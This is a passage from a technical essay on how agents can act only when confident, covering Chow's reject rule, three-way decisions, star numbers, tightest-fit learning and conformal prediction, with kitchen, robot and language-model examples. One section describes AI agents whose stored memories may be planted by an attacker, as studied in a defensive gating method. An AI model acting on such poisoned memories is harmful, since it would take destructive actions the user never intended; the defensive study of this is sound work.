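Very general classes contain such a class, even though nobody would choose it on purpose. The set of all computer programs, for example, includes every rule and every version of it with one exception added. Simple-looking classes can have the same problem. Suppose a customer accepts a burrito only if it contains every ingredient on a secret list. There are 20 ingredients in ten pairs, such as corn or flour tortilla and black or pinto beans, and every burrito has one from each pair, which makes 1,024 possible burritos. For each burrito, the secret list could be exactly its ten ingredients, in which case the customer would refuse the other 1,023. If the customer keeps refusing,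 the lists for all the untried burritos remain possible, so the agent may have to say "I don't know" about all 1,024.

A learner that is allowed to make mistakes does much better on concepts of this kind. Li and colleagues note that it can guess "no" whenever it is uncertain and be wrong at most n + 1 times with n features, or 21 times here. For a learner that must never be wrong, the number of "I don't know"s can grow in proportion to 2^(n/2). Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, treats the ban on errors as the limiting case in which the penalty for a wrong answer grows without bound. In that limit, no finite number of examples guarantees useful coverage, even for rectangles like those on the papaya chart. Jiang credits this result to Kivinen (1995). At any fixed penalty, the number of examples needed grows only moderately with the number of features.

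This suggests giving up strict unanimity and letting simpler hypotheses count for more. Naming one recipe among a million takes about 20 extra bits, so a learner that halves a hypothesis's weight for each bit gives every h_z roughly a millionth of the weight of h. It can then be almost sure about a recipe that nobody has labelled. But the one-step proof no longer applies, because the learner is overruling a hypothesis that fits all the evidence. Whether this is wise depends on how often the world contains exceptions that are awkward to describe. For example, a rule that approves of mixing cleaning products is shorter without the clause that forbids combining bleach and ammonia, which give off a toxic gas when mixed.

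## How large the certain region is and how sure is sure enough

A learner that no longer insists on unanimity has to decide how sure it must be before it acts, and that depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a wrong act costs 100, asking the kitchen's owner costs 5 and a right act costs nothing. If a burrito is good with probability p, making it costs 100(1 − p) on average. This is at most 5 when p is at least 0.95, so the agent should make the burritos that it is at least 95% sure of and ask about the others. In general, if a wrong act costs C and asking costs c, the agent should act when

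p ≥ 1 − c/C.

Engineers call this Chow's rule. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) also showed how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rate. Suppose that raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.92 makes the agent abstain on another 1% of cases. The agent was between 90% and 92% sure of those cases, so about 9% of them would have been mistakes, and the error rate over all cases falls by about 0.09 percentage points. Adding up such steps gives the whole error rate without any labelled cases, as long as the probabilities are right.

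### Two thresholds from six costs

Rough set theory arrives at the same number by a different route. Yao, in *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)*, treats the three regions as three actions: accept, reject, and abstain or defer. Two thresholds separate them, one expressing how much wrong acceptance the designer tolerates and the other how much wrong rejection. Liu, Yao and Li (2011), in *Three-way Investment Decisions with Decision-theoretic Rough Sets*, give the formulas. Each action has one cost if the case falls under the concept and another if it doesn't, which makes six costs in all. The threshold for accepting is

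α = (A − B) / [(A − B) + (D − E)],

where A is the cost of accepting a bad case, B of asking about a bad case, D of asking about a good case and E of accepting a good case. With the kitchen's costs, α is 95/(95 + 5), or 0.95 again.

The threshold for refusing depends on the loss from turning down a good burrito. If that loss is 20 and refusing a bad burrito loses nothing, the corresponding formula gives 5/(5 + 15), or 0.25. The agent then refuses without asking when it is at most 25% sure the burrito is good, asks between 25% and 95%, and acts above that. If the loss from refusing a good burrito is less than about 5.26, asking never has the lowest expected loss, and the region where the agent asks disappears. At a loss of 1, the agent should refuse any burrito it is less than 99% sure is good.

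Liu and colleagues apply the method to eight types of oilfield, where the costs alone determine how wide the boundary region is. For one type, the company should drill if the chance of oil is above 40%, walk away if it is below 17% and pay for further study in between. For another, the thresholds are 65% and 62%, so further study is hardly ever worthwhile. If the chance of oil is 35%, the company should therefore study the first type further but walk away from the second, though the evidence is equally strong in both.

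The threshold rises with the loss from a wrong act. If asking still carries a loss of 5, the threshold is 0.995 when a wrong act carries a loss of 1,000, and 0.999995 when the loss is a million. It reaches 1 only if the loss from a wrong act grows without limit or asking carries no loss. Liu and colleagues note that setting the two thresholds to 1 and 0 gives Pawlak's original rough sets. His lower approximation, like the rule that every surviving hypothesis must agree, therefore corresponds to a threshold of 1, and a designer can choose a lower one.

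### When the probabilities are wrong

Chow's rule is optimal only if the agent's probabilities are correct, and high thresholds leave very little room for error. Suppose a wrong act carries a loss of a million and asking carries a loss of 5, so the agent should act only if it is more than 99.9995% sure. If it is 99.9998% sure that an item is a burrito, it acts. But if the true figure is 99.9988%, the expected loss from acting is 12, more than the loss from asking. Checking such figures also takes many tests, since being 95% confident that a failure rate is below five in a million requires about 600,000 tests without a failure.

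*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that errors in the estimated probabilities make Chow's rule suboptimal, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. This worked better than Chow's rule on remote-sensing images. For example, a mushroom sorter whose scores for chanterelles are too high could require a score of 0.99 to call something a chanterelle but only 0.95 to call it a button mushroom.

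Sometimes no threshold is good enough. Suppose an agent gives a score of 0.97 both to familiar burritos, nearly all of which are good, and to burritos with a strange additive, half of which are bad. Any threshold on that score accepts both kinds or neither. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) reports an argument by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri that abstaining below a confidence threshold is generally suboptimal unless the learned predictor is the best possible one. They proposed learning a second function that only decides when to abstain and can be of a different kind from the predictor. This function could check for the additive directly, but it would still need examples to learn that additives matter.

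### What abstaining is worth

Chow's rule takes the probabilities as given, but a learner has to estimate them from examples. Jiang worked out how much the option of abstaining helps such a learner at each point on the scale, starting from a scoring rule that Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed to stop rewarding language models for guessing. At a confidence threshold t, a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). A wrong answer therefore scores −1 at a threshold of 0.5, −3 at 0.75 and −9 at 0.9. At the 0.9 threshold, a model that is exactly 90% sure expects to score 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 by answering, the same as by abstaining.

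An abstention loses 1 point relative to a perfect score, and a wrong answer loses K = 1/(1 − t) points, where t is the threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, K is 10. In the kitchen, a wrong act loses 20 times as much as asking, so K is 20 and t is 0.95. Jiang measures a learner by its average loss under the worst combination of a true concept in the class and a distribution of cases. The gain from abstention is the lowest such loss for learners that must always answer, divided by the lowest for learners that may abstain.

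For yes-or-no questions, abstaining gains nothing when the threshold t is at most 0.5, because a learner can toss a fair coin instead and lose K/2 on average. At these thresholds K is at most 2, so the toss loses no more on average than abstaining does.

Above 0.5, the gain can be anything from 1 to K/2, depending on the hypothesis class:

| Hypothesis class | Kitchen example | Gain from abstaining |
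|---|---|---|
| Threshold functions | a sauce keeps up to some temperature | grows in proportion to K |
| Full tables | every dish has its own answer, with no pattern | exactly K/2 |
| Monotone conjunctions | a burrito must contain every ingredient on a list | grows with log K |
| Intervals | the chilli must be between two limits | stays below a fixed number |
| Half-planes | a weighted total of salt and chilli must stay under a limit | stays below a fixed number |

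The last three rows apply when there are many examples compared with K.

In a full table, seen cases give no information about unseen ones, so in the worst case a guess about an unseen case has a 50% chance of being wrong. Guessing then has an expected loss of K/2, compared with 1 for abstaining. At a threshold of 0.9, that makes the expected loss from guessing five times as large. If the learner abstains on every unseen case, its expected loss equals the chance that the next case is new. A designer can estimate this chance from the share of cases seen exactly once. If 200 of the last 1,000 orders were for dishes ordered only once, the next order has about a 20% chance of being for a new dish.

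Abstaining helps least when there is a default answer with rare exceptions. Suppose each unseen burrito has a 5% chance of being bad. Under the kitchen's penalties, acting has an average penalty of 5 and asking also has a penalty of 5, so the agent gains nothing by asking. Jiang showed that the worst case for intervals and half-planes has essentially this form. The result is uncomfortable because hidden poisons are also rare exceptions to a good default. Abstaining prevents the deaths, but on the designer's own scale, the penalty for lost meals and questions is about as large as the penalty for the deaths would have been.

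How sure a learner should be before it answers also depends on its designer's attitude to bad luck. Jiang proved that for some classes, no single learner comes close to the best achievable loss in both ordinary and very unlucky runs. A learner that does well in ordinary runs answers on most of the possible exceptions and occasionally incurs a large loss on one. Abstaining on all of them avoids that loss but incurs the loss from abstaining every time.

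### The price of never being wrong

When no errors are allowed, the coverage a learner can guarantee depends on the *star number* of its hypothesis class. A set of cases is a star for a concept in the class if, for each case in the set, the class contains another concept that classifies that case differently but agrees on all the others in the set. The star number is the size of the largest star.

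For the sauce that keeps up to some temperature, the star number is 2. If the limit is 20 °C, the temperatures 19 °C and 21 °C form a star, because moving the limit to 18 °C changes only the verdict on 19 °C, and moving it to 22 °C changes only the verdict on 21 °C. If 25 °C is added, the three temperatures no longer form a star, because any limit that includes 25 °C also includes 21 °C.

A small star number means high coverage. Suppose somebody has tested the sauce at 99 temperatures drawn at random, and a customer proposes another from the same distribution. The agent abstains only if the new temperature falls between the highest safe one and the lowest unsafe one, which would make the new temperature either the highest safe or the lowest unsafe of all 100. By exchangeability, the agent therefore abstains on at most 2% of cases on average, and it is never wrong.

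Jiang proved that for star number s and n examples, the worst-case share of abstentions lies between min(s, n + 1)/(2e(n + 1)) and min(s, n + 1)/(n + 1). If s is infinite, the lower limit is 1/(2e), about 18%, however many examples the learner has seen. The true share can be much higher, as with the earlier class of a rule for a million recipes and every version of it with one exception. If the rule is right and the recipes are equally common, 1,000 examples leave at least 99.9% of recipes unseen, and a learner that must never be wrong has to abstain on every unseen recipe.

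Such a class can still be easy for a learner that is allowed some mistakes. The usual measure of difficulty for such a learner is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved that a learner can reach any desired accuracy from a limited number of examples, whatever their distribution, if and only if this dimension is finite. The class of single exceptions has a star number of a million but a VC dimension of only 1, because no concept in it has more than one exceptional recipe.

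Intervals also have an infinite star number, even though four tastings settled a good deal in the chilli example. This is only because of the case where no tasting has been good, when any untested amount could lie in the one narrow range that the owner likes. Once the agent has a good example, it is unsure only about the gaps on either side of the known good amounts. If good amounts are common, 99 random tastings leave it unsure about at most roughly 4% of new cases.

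With two features, good examples help less. Suppose papayas are tasty when colour and softness, each scored from 0 to 10, are both between 2 and 5, and the bad papayas at the market all have scores that add up to 15, such as 6 and 9 or 7 and 8. For any bad papaya the newcomer hasn't tried, a rectangle that stretches from the tasty papayas just far enough to include it contains no other bad papaya. Trying a million other bad papayas therefore doesn't prove that this one is bad, and a learner that must be sure of every answer says "I don't know" about it.

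This is why Kivinen's negative result holds for rectangles. According to Jiang, Kivinen also showed that the number of examples needed to learn monotone conjunctions grows faster than any polynomial in the number of features.

### Being sure only about what to accept

The newcomer in the last example can't tell whether the papayas scoring 7 and 8 are tasty, but this isn't a practical problem for somebody who only wants to eat good papayas and can leave those on the stall. The negative results above count a learner as failing when it can't be sure that a bad case is bad. An agent that acts only in the certain region needs certainty only about the cases it accepts. It can treat "surely not" and "don't know" alike, unless it wants to avoid asking needless questions.

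A learner can manage with far fewer examples if it only has to be certain about the cases it accepts. Blumer and colleagues illustrate this with the concept of a man of "medium build", which they define as a weight between 150 and 185 pounds and a height between 5'4" and 6'0". The learner doesn't know these limits. It looks at men who have already been classified and records the lowest and highest weight and height among those of medium build. If it has seen three men of medium build, who are 155 pounds and 5'6", 170 pounds and 5'11", and 180 pounds and 5'8", it accepts only men who weigh 155 to 180 pounds and are 5'6" to 5'11" tall. If it has seen no men of medium build, it accepts nobody.

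Lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania call this rule the "tightest fit". It never wrongly accepts anyone, because the true rectangle contains all the men of medium build in the sample and so contains the smallest rectangle around them. As with agreement among hypotheses, the guarantee holds for each individual case, including cases an agent designs itself. The tightest fit depends only on the positive examples, and it is the certain region for this class because every rectangle consistent with the sample contains it and it is itself consistent with the sample.

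The remaining question is how much it misses. Blumer and colleagues prove their bound as follows:

1. Along the inside of each edge of the true rectangle, mark a strip just wide enough to contain a fraction ε/4 of the population.
2. If the sample includes a man from each of the four strips, the tightest fit reaches into all four. Everyone it misses is then in one of the strips, so it misses at most a fraction ε of the population.
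3. A sample of m men has no one from a given strip with probability at most (1 − ε/4)^m. The chance that this happens for at least one strip is at most four times that, which is no more than 4e^(−εm/4).
4. This chance is at most δ if m ≥ (4/ε) ln(4/δ).

With ε and δ both at 5%, 351 examples are enough for any distribution of heights and weights. For rectangles with n features instead of two, the bound is (2n/ε) ln(2n/δ). Twenty features need 5,348 examples, whereas a rough set with twenty yes-or-no features had over a million granules to test separately.

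The fraction ε refers to the whole population, which can make the bound less useful than it looks. If only 4% of men had a medium build, a learner that accepted nobody would miss only 4% and so satisfy a 5% bound. The tightest fit uses only positive examples, so a designer can collect just those. The same proof then shows that 351 randomly chosen men of medium build are enough for the learner to miss at most 5% of such men. An agent that has to make burritos could likewise learn from a supply of good burritos made by people.

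The tightest fit works this way for any class that is *closed under intersection*, meaning that the overlap of any concepts in the class is also in the class. Rectangles have this property because the overlap of two rectangles is a rectangle. So do monotone conjunctions, which here are lists of required ingredients. If one customer requires beans and another requires lime, the burritos that satisfy both are those containing beans and lime, which is another such list. The tightest fit is the list of ingredients that all the good burritos so far have shared, so the agent requires lime until it sees a good burrito without any. By an argument like the one for the strips, 2,397 good burritos are enough for 20 ingredients at the 5% levels. However, Kivinen's result makes certainty on both sides impractical for this class when there are many ingredients.

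A tightest fit can also handle the poisoned burrito, which was a serious problem for conservative concepts. Suppose the agent measures 10,000 chemicals and learns a permitted range for each. None of the good burritos contained botulinum toxin, so its permitted range is zero to zero, and the agent refuses any burrito with a trace of it. Nobody has to identify the toxin as a danger, but it has to be among the chemicals measured. The bound requires about 5.2 million good burritos, a large number, but one that doesn't grow exponentially with the number of chemicals. The agent still refuses a new hot sauce until an example includes it.

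### Where the one-sided guarantee fails

This guarantee assumes realisability, which here means that the true concept is a rectangle, with a separate permitted range for each chemical. The assumption fails if two chemicals are harmless alone but toxic together, because a rectangle allows every combination of permitted amounts. If each chemical appeared in some good burritos, but never both in the same one, the agent would accept a burrito with both, and the guarantee doesn't cover that mistake.

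Wrong labels are also more dangerous here than they were for rough sets, where marking an edible food as inedible made the agent lose a whole granule of coverage. One bad burrito marked as good extends the fit out to that burrito. If the owner approves 3, 4 and 5 grams of chilli and somebody records 9 grams as good by mistake, the agent accepts everything from 3 to 9 grams. The agreement rule can allow for one wrong label, which would narrow this to 4 to 5 grams.

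Many ordinary classes are not closed under intersection. For example, two half-planes can overlap in a wedge, which is not a half-plane, so there may be no smallest half-plane around the good examples. If all the tested burritos were good, the certain region is the polygon whose corners are the outermost ones on a chart of salt against chilli. If the burritos people make all lie on a circle on that chart, the agent is never sure of a new one, because a straight line can separate any point on a circle from the others. If they were spread evenly over the inside of the circle, the polygon would soon cover most of them. Whether an agent with this class can act at all therefore depends on where the natural cases lie.

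Closure under intersection isn't enough to make an agent useful. The class of all possible sets is closed under intersection, but its tightest fit around the good examples is just those examples. A useful class also has to be limited, as rectangles are by having only four edges.

If one of the million recipes might be poisonous and nobody knows which, the agent can't be certain that any untested recipe is safe, because each is the poisonous one under some surviving hypothesis. A single unknown exception therefore removes the benefit of wanting certainty only about what to accept.

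Such an agent can use Chow's rule to decide whether to act or ask. If exactly one of the million recipes is poisonous, and each is equally likely to be the one, an untested recipe picked at random at the start has a one-in-a-million chance of being poisonous. With a penalty of 5 for asking, the agent should make the recipe if the designer sets the penalty for a poisoning below 5 million, and ask if it is set higher. The one-in-a-million chance depends on the agent picking recipes in a way that is unrelated to which one is poisonous.

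## Conformal prediction and a chosen error rate

Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities, but *conformal prediction* can give an error guarantee even with a poor model. The designer chooses an error rate α, and the method uses the model's scores to build a set of possible labels that omits the true label with probability at most α. The true concept doesn't have to be in the hypothesis class, but the data must be exchangeable, and the guarantee holds only on average.

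### A cut-off from 99 burritos

Suppose the agent has a model that estimates the probability that a burrito is good. The most common version of the method, split conformal prediction, works as follows when α is 0.05:

1. Train the model on one batch of labelled burritos and then leave it unchanged.
2. Take 99 other labelled burritos, called the calibration set. Score each one by 1 minus the probability that the model gave to its true label, so that a high score marks a bad miss.
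3. Sort the 99 scores. The cut-off is the score in position (1 − α)(99 + 1) = 95, counting from the smallest.
4. For a new burrito, work out the score for "good" and the score for "bad". The *prediction set* contains each label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the 95th smallest score is 0.7, a label stays in the set when the model gives it a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives a burrito a 90% probability of being good, the prediction set is {good}. If the probability is 60%, the set is {good, bad}. With a more accurate model, the cut-off might be 0.3, and a label would then need a probability of at least 70%. The burrito at 60% would have an empty set, because neither label fits it as well as true labels usually do.

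The certain region consists of the cases whose prediction set is {good}. Cases with the set {bad} count as surely outside the concept, and cases with both labels or neither form the boundary region.

The proof relies on ranks:

1. Consider the new burrito's score for its true label, which nobody knows yet. Together with the calibration scores, this makes 100 scores.
2. The model doesn't change during calibration, so if the 100 burritos are exchangeable, their scores are too. Ties aside, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100.
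3. The new score is no higher than the cut-off exactly when its rank is 95 or lower, which has a probability of 95%.
4. In that case, the true label is in the prediction set.

Ties can only raise the probability. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) states the ranking step as a separate lemma and calls it a key component of the method.

The proof does not require an accurate model. A very inaccurate model produces high scores, which lead to a high cut-off and to prediction sets that usually contain both labels, so the agent rarely acts. This is why *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* calls the choice of score the most important decision in using the method. An older version, full conformal prediction, uses all the data for both training and calibration. This makes better use of scarce examples but requires retraining the model for each label the new case might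 have.

### What the 5% covers

An agent that acts only when the prediction set is {good} makes a mistake if it acts and the burrito is bad. The set is then missing the true label, which happens with probability at most α = 5%. So the probability that the agent acts and is wrong is at most α.

The kitchen's owner will probably care more about how many of the burritos that the agent makes are bad. This share can be much higher, because

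P(wrong, given that the agent acts) = P(acts and is wrong) / P(acts) ≤ α / P(acts).

If α is 0.05 and the agent acts in 10% of cases, the bound is 0.5. If it acts in 5% of cases or fewer, the bound is at least 1 and guarantees nothing. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same warning about its system for checking that a software tool still behaves like the one an agent's designers approved. The paper bounds the chance that the system decides and is wrong, and points out that this doesn't imply a low error rate among the cases it decides.

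A model that is confident about the wrong burritos can come close to the bound. Suppose that out of every 1,000 burritos, the model gives 900 a 50% chance of being good and the other 100 a 99% chance, but 45 of those 100 are bad. The true label then has a score of at most 0.5 for 95.5% of burritos, so with a large calibration set the cut-off is 0.5. The 900 doubtful burritos get both labels, and the agent makes only the 100 confident ones, of which 45% are bad. The method's guarantee still holds, since the true label is missing for only 4.5% of all burritos.

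The 5% is also an average over calibration sets. With 99 independent calibration cases, the true error rate varies from one set to another with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, and about one set in 20 leaves an error rate above 9%. A designer who wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5% can use the 98th smallest score as the cut-off instead of the 95th. Full conformal prediction lacks this protection. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* constructs a score for which, with a probability of nearly α, the data set produces prediction sets that miss every future label, even though the error rate averaged over data sets is still no more than α.

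### Calibrating on the harmful cases

A designer who mainly wants to avoid bad burritos can calibrate on bad burritos alone. If the calibration set has 99 of them, the agent makes a new burrito only when at most four of the 99 score at least as high as the new one under the model. By the same ranking argument, a bad burrito passes this test with probability at most 5%, however many good burritos there are.

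This changes the bound on mistakes among the burritos that the agent makes:

P(bad, given that the agent acts) ≤ α × P(bad) / P(acts).

If 1% of burritos are bad and the agent acts on half of all cases, at most 0.1% of the burritos it makes are bad. The remedy also deals with the overconfident model. Suppose half of the 900 doubtful burritos are bad. Together with the 45 bad ones that look excellent, that makes 495 bad burritos. Those 45 are 9% of the total, so looking excellent isn't enough to rule out "bad" at the 5% level, and with a large calibration set the agent makes nothing. The agent also makes nothing if the designer has fewer than 19 bad examples, because the 5% cut-off is then infinite and no burrito can pass.

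In 2023, Ren and colleagues applied conformal prediction to robots that plan with language models, in a system called KnowNo. The system gave the robot several possible next steps, and the robot proceeded if only one remained in the prediction set. Otherwise it asked a person for help.

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2026) calibrated a robot using only harmful cases. The robot arm tilts an opaque bottle that is either full of rice or empty, and it must not spill any. A learned model predicts the probability of a spill over the next few movements, and the arm stops if this probability is too high. The model that used only a camera couldn't distinguish full bottles from empty ones. It gave a probability below 20% to more than half of the movements that caused a spill.

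The researchers let the robot spill rice 50 times and set the threshold so that at most 12% of spills should get past the check. The camera-only model had rated some of these spills as so unlikely that its threshold had to be 0.02. For a second model, which also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger, the threshold was 0.24. Kim and colleagues then ran 50 trials with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one for each model:

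| Model | Spills with a full bottle | Harmless pours allowed with an empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both spill rates are close enough to 12% for chance to explain the difference. Calibration made the two robots about equally safe, and the touch sensor let one of them do more than three times as much. The sensor is like the extra column that splits a granule in a rough set, except that the designer fixed the error rate first, so all of the benefit went to coverage.

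### No useful guarantee for each case

Calibrating on bad burritos still gives only an error rate averaged over bad burritos. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure, using a range that is right for 95% of patients. The range could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as it is right often enough for older patients. Each patient would prefer a 95% chance that the range is right for someone with exactly their age, history and symptoms.

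Vladimir Vovk proved in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the distribution. To see why, suppose the agent weighs burritos so finely that no two ever match, and it now has one that looks excellent. In one possible world, all burritos like this one are good. A second world is the same, except that every burrito within a narrow range of weights around this one's is bad. If the range is narrow enough, almost certainly no calibration burrito falls inside it, so the agent would have the same data in both worlds and would produce the same prediction set.

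A guarantee for this particular burrito has to hold in both worlds. In the world with the sliver, the burrito is bad, so the set must include "bad" with a probability of at least 95%, however good the burrito looks. The same is true of every other burrito, so the agent could leave out "bad" at most 5% of the time, and chance rather than evidence would determine when. When the prediction is a number, such as a change in blood pressure, the range has infinite expected length. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) still treats this as a fundamental limit. The agreement rule failed for the same reason when its hypothesis class contained every possible single exception.

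Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement: the range must be right for at least 95% of every group that makes up at least a tenth of all patients. A simple way to meet it is to run the ordinary method with an error rate of 0.5%, because even if all the errors fell within one group, 0.5% of all patients is only 5% of a group a tenth that size. However, the resulting ranges are much wider, and they proved that no method can do essentially better if it has to protect every possible group of that size.

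A designer can do better by defining the groups in advance and calibrating each one separately. At the 5% level, each group needs at least 19 calibration cases. If the features have only a few possible values, each granule in a rough set can be its own group.

### Why a worst-case agent wants sets

The cases an agent acts on also form a group, the one that matters most for safety. Nobody can specify this group in advance, because it depends on the prediction sets. Research on how an agent should use prediction sets has produced a way to handle this group too.

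Chow's rule suits an agent that wants the best average outcome. An agent that guards against the worst case instead chooses, for each case, an action and a floor that the outcome must reach with probability at least 1 − α. It wants its floors to be as high as possible on average. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2025 result by Kiyani and colleagues, which shows that this agent loses nothing by first forming a prediction set and then choosing the action with the best worst outcome over the labels in the set.

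Given a valid prediction set, the floor is the worst outcome of the chosen action over the labels in the set. The agent does at least this well whenever the true label is in the set, which happens with probability at least 1 − α. Conversely, suppose a policy's outcome reaches its floor with probability at least 1 − α. The labels for which its action reaches the floor then form a valid prediction set, and the action with the best worst-case outcome over that set guarantees at least the policy's floor on every label in it.

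Suppose a good burrito is worth 1, one that is too spicy is worth 0.4, a poisonous one is worth −100, and asking the owner is worth 0. If the prediction set is {good}, the agent makes the burrito. If it is {good, poisonous}, the worst outcome of making it is −100, so the agent asks. If it is {good, too spicy}, the worst outcome is 0.4, so the agent makes the burrito even though it can't tell which label is right. Guarding against the worst case thus leads to a more useful version of the rule "act only on the sure cases", in which the agent has to be sure only about differences that would make acting worse than asking.

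This 2025 guarantee was also an average over all cases. Zhu and colleagues note that a policy can look safe overall while being unsafe whenever it recommends surgery, because many safer decisions offset the operations that go wrong. They therefore require the promise to hold with probability at least 1 − α for each action separately, among the cases where the agent takes that action. In the kitchen, this would lower the bound on the share of burritos made that are bad from 0.5 to 0.05.

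Calibration becomes harder because changing a threshold changes which cases lead to surgery, and those are the cases on which the threshold has to work. For a fixed list of possible actions, Zhu and colleagues deal with this by calibrating all the thresholds together. On two real data sets, including one for medical diagnosis, their method made far fewer errors within each action than earlier conformal methods, and its overall results were competitive.

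The stricter guarantee reduces the share of cases the policy covers. Suppose a specialised treatment is best for a few easy cases and poor for the rest, while a default treatment is fairly good for everyone. An ideal policy would use the specialised treatment on exactly the easy cases. The conformal version may use the default for patients near the dividing line, because it has to certify the whole group that its rule selects.

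### Acting when every remaining world is safe

Akewar and Ranjan (2026), in *SafeCommit*, apply prediction sets to AI agents that rely on stored memories, which may be out of date or planted by an attacker. Suppose a user asks such an agent to delete some temporary files and email a colleague that the job is done. Its memory contains a folder and an address. There may be three possible situations, which Akewar and Ranjan call worlds:

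- The memory is right, and both actions are safe.
- Somebody has started using the folder for shared results, so deleting it would be harmful.
- The address is out of date or an attacker inserted it, so sending the email would be harmful.

The agent scores each world by how badly it fits the evidence, such as the age and source of each record. It drops the worlds whose scores exceed a conformal cut-off and takes an action only if it is safe in every remaining world. In the example, deleting the files and sending the email are both blocked at first. The agent can check who owns the folder or look up the address, and either check may rule out the world that blocks one of the actions. If no check helps, the agent waits, asks somebody or gives up.

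This is the agreement rule with possible worlds in place of hypotheses. If the true world is still on the list, any action that is safe in every world on the list is safe in the true one. The rule can therefore allow a harmful action only if the cut-off removed the true world, which happens with probability at most α.

However, the list may never have included the true world. If this failure of realisability has probability β, the probability of a harmful action is at most β + (1 − β)α, which is no more than α + β. More calibration can't reduce the added β, because calibration only determines which of the listed worlds to keep.

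Akewar and Ranjan tested the method in a controlled simulation, with α at 5% and three to six worlds in each episode:

| Agent | Harmful actions | Tasks completed | Gave up or deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the single likeliest world | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% |
| SafeCommit without checks | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% |
| SafeCommit with up to two checks | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% |

Without checks, the agent caused harm in only 2.5% of episodes, largely because it acted in 47.2% of them and refused the rest. About 5.3% of its actions were harmful, slightly more than the 5% that the designer chose. Allowing checks let the agent take on the tasks it had refused with almost no extra harm, and it needed only 0.55 checks per episode on average. The choice of check also mattered, since an agent that made one check at random and then acted on its best guess caused harm in 4.8% of episodes.

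These figures come from a simulation in which every check gave a correct answer, the agent knew exactly which actions were safe in each possible world, and the true world was always among those it considered. Akewar and Ranjan call it a proof of concept and don't expect deployed agents to achieve the same numbers. They also tested the agent with the true world removed in about 10% of episodes. Harmful actions rose to 10.1%, below the bound of 15.1%, but the agent still never gave up or deferred. With the true world missing, a harmful action could be safe in every remaining world, and the agent had no sign that anything was missing.

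### Conformal gates and plain thresholds

*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares a conformal gate with a simpler rule, such as "act if the model is at least 95% sure", to see whether the gate catches more mistakes. Groups of three language models discussed multiple-choice questions over four rounds, and each model gave a probability for every answer. The system averaged the probabilities and formed a prediction set from them. If the set contained a single answer, the system gave that answer, and otherwise it passed the question to a person.

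The dangerous cases were the ones where all three models agreed on a wrong answer. This happened for 586 of 4,158 test questions in eight subjects. A good gate would pass these questions to a person without also passing on the 3,434 questions where the models agreed on the right answer:

| Gate | Wrong agreements caught | Right agreements passed on needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal, α = 5% | 81.9% | 31.9% |
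| Fixed threshold of 95% | 79.4% | 26.8% |
| Threshold tuned on calibration data | 79.7% | 33.5% |
| Threshold on how spread out the probabilities are, also tuned | 80.0% | 35.1% |

The conformal gate caught slightly more errors than the fixed threshold but also raised more false alarms, so neither was clearly better. Wang and colleagues conclude that simple thresholds are competitive. This isn't surprising, because their conformal method also uses a threshold, keeping the answers whose average probability exceeds a certain level. Calibration adds a way to choose that level so that the set is guaranteed to contain the true answer at least 95% of the time. The set also gives the person who takes over a short list of plausible answers.

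The results for single subjects show how an agent can use up the errors its chosen rate allows. In mathematics, the models agreed on a wrong answer for only 35 of 676 questions, or about 5%. With α also at 5%, the cut-off could be low enough to let nearly all of these mistakes through, and the gate caught just four of them. With the same α in law, where the models were much weaker, the gate caught 97.5% of the wrong agreements but also held back 95.9% of the right ones, so the agent hardly ever acted.

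Wang and colleagues also tried letting the system stop as soon as any round produced a single answer. In the cases it settled before the last round, it was right 90.0% to 96.8% of the time, depending on the subject. The guarantee doesn't cover this version because it applies to a round chosen in advance. A system that checks after every round has several chances to stop on a single wrong answer.

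### Choosing a smaller error rate

Taylor and colleagues (2016) accepted that conformal prediction can detect ambiguous cases, but objected that prediction sets that are right 95% of the time are not good enough when even one error could be very harmful.

The obvious reply is to choose a smaller α. The mathematics allows any value above zero, but the calibration set has to grow. As *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes, the cut-off with n calibration cases is infinite when α is below 1/(n + 1). Every label is then in every set, and the agent never acts. The smallest usable calibration sets are:

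| Error rate α | Fewest calibration cases |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 |
| 1 in a million | 999,999 |

Even these numbers are optimistic. With the minimum number of calibration cases, the cut-off is the highest score in the calibration set, so one bad burrito that the model rated as almost certainly good, or one good burrito labelled as bad, can stop the agent from acting at all. Also, α limits how often the agent acts and is wrong across all cases, rather than just the cases where it acts. If the agent acts in 10% of cases and at most one in a million of the burritos it makes may be poisonous, α has to be one in ten million, which requires 9,999,999 calibration cases.

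Repeated decisions require an even larger calibration set. If an agent makes 100 decisions, a simple way to keep the chance of any harmful mistake below 5% is to allow a 0.05% chance for each decision. The calibration set then needs at least 1,999 cases.

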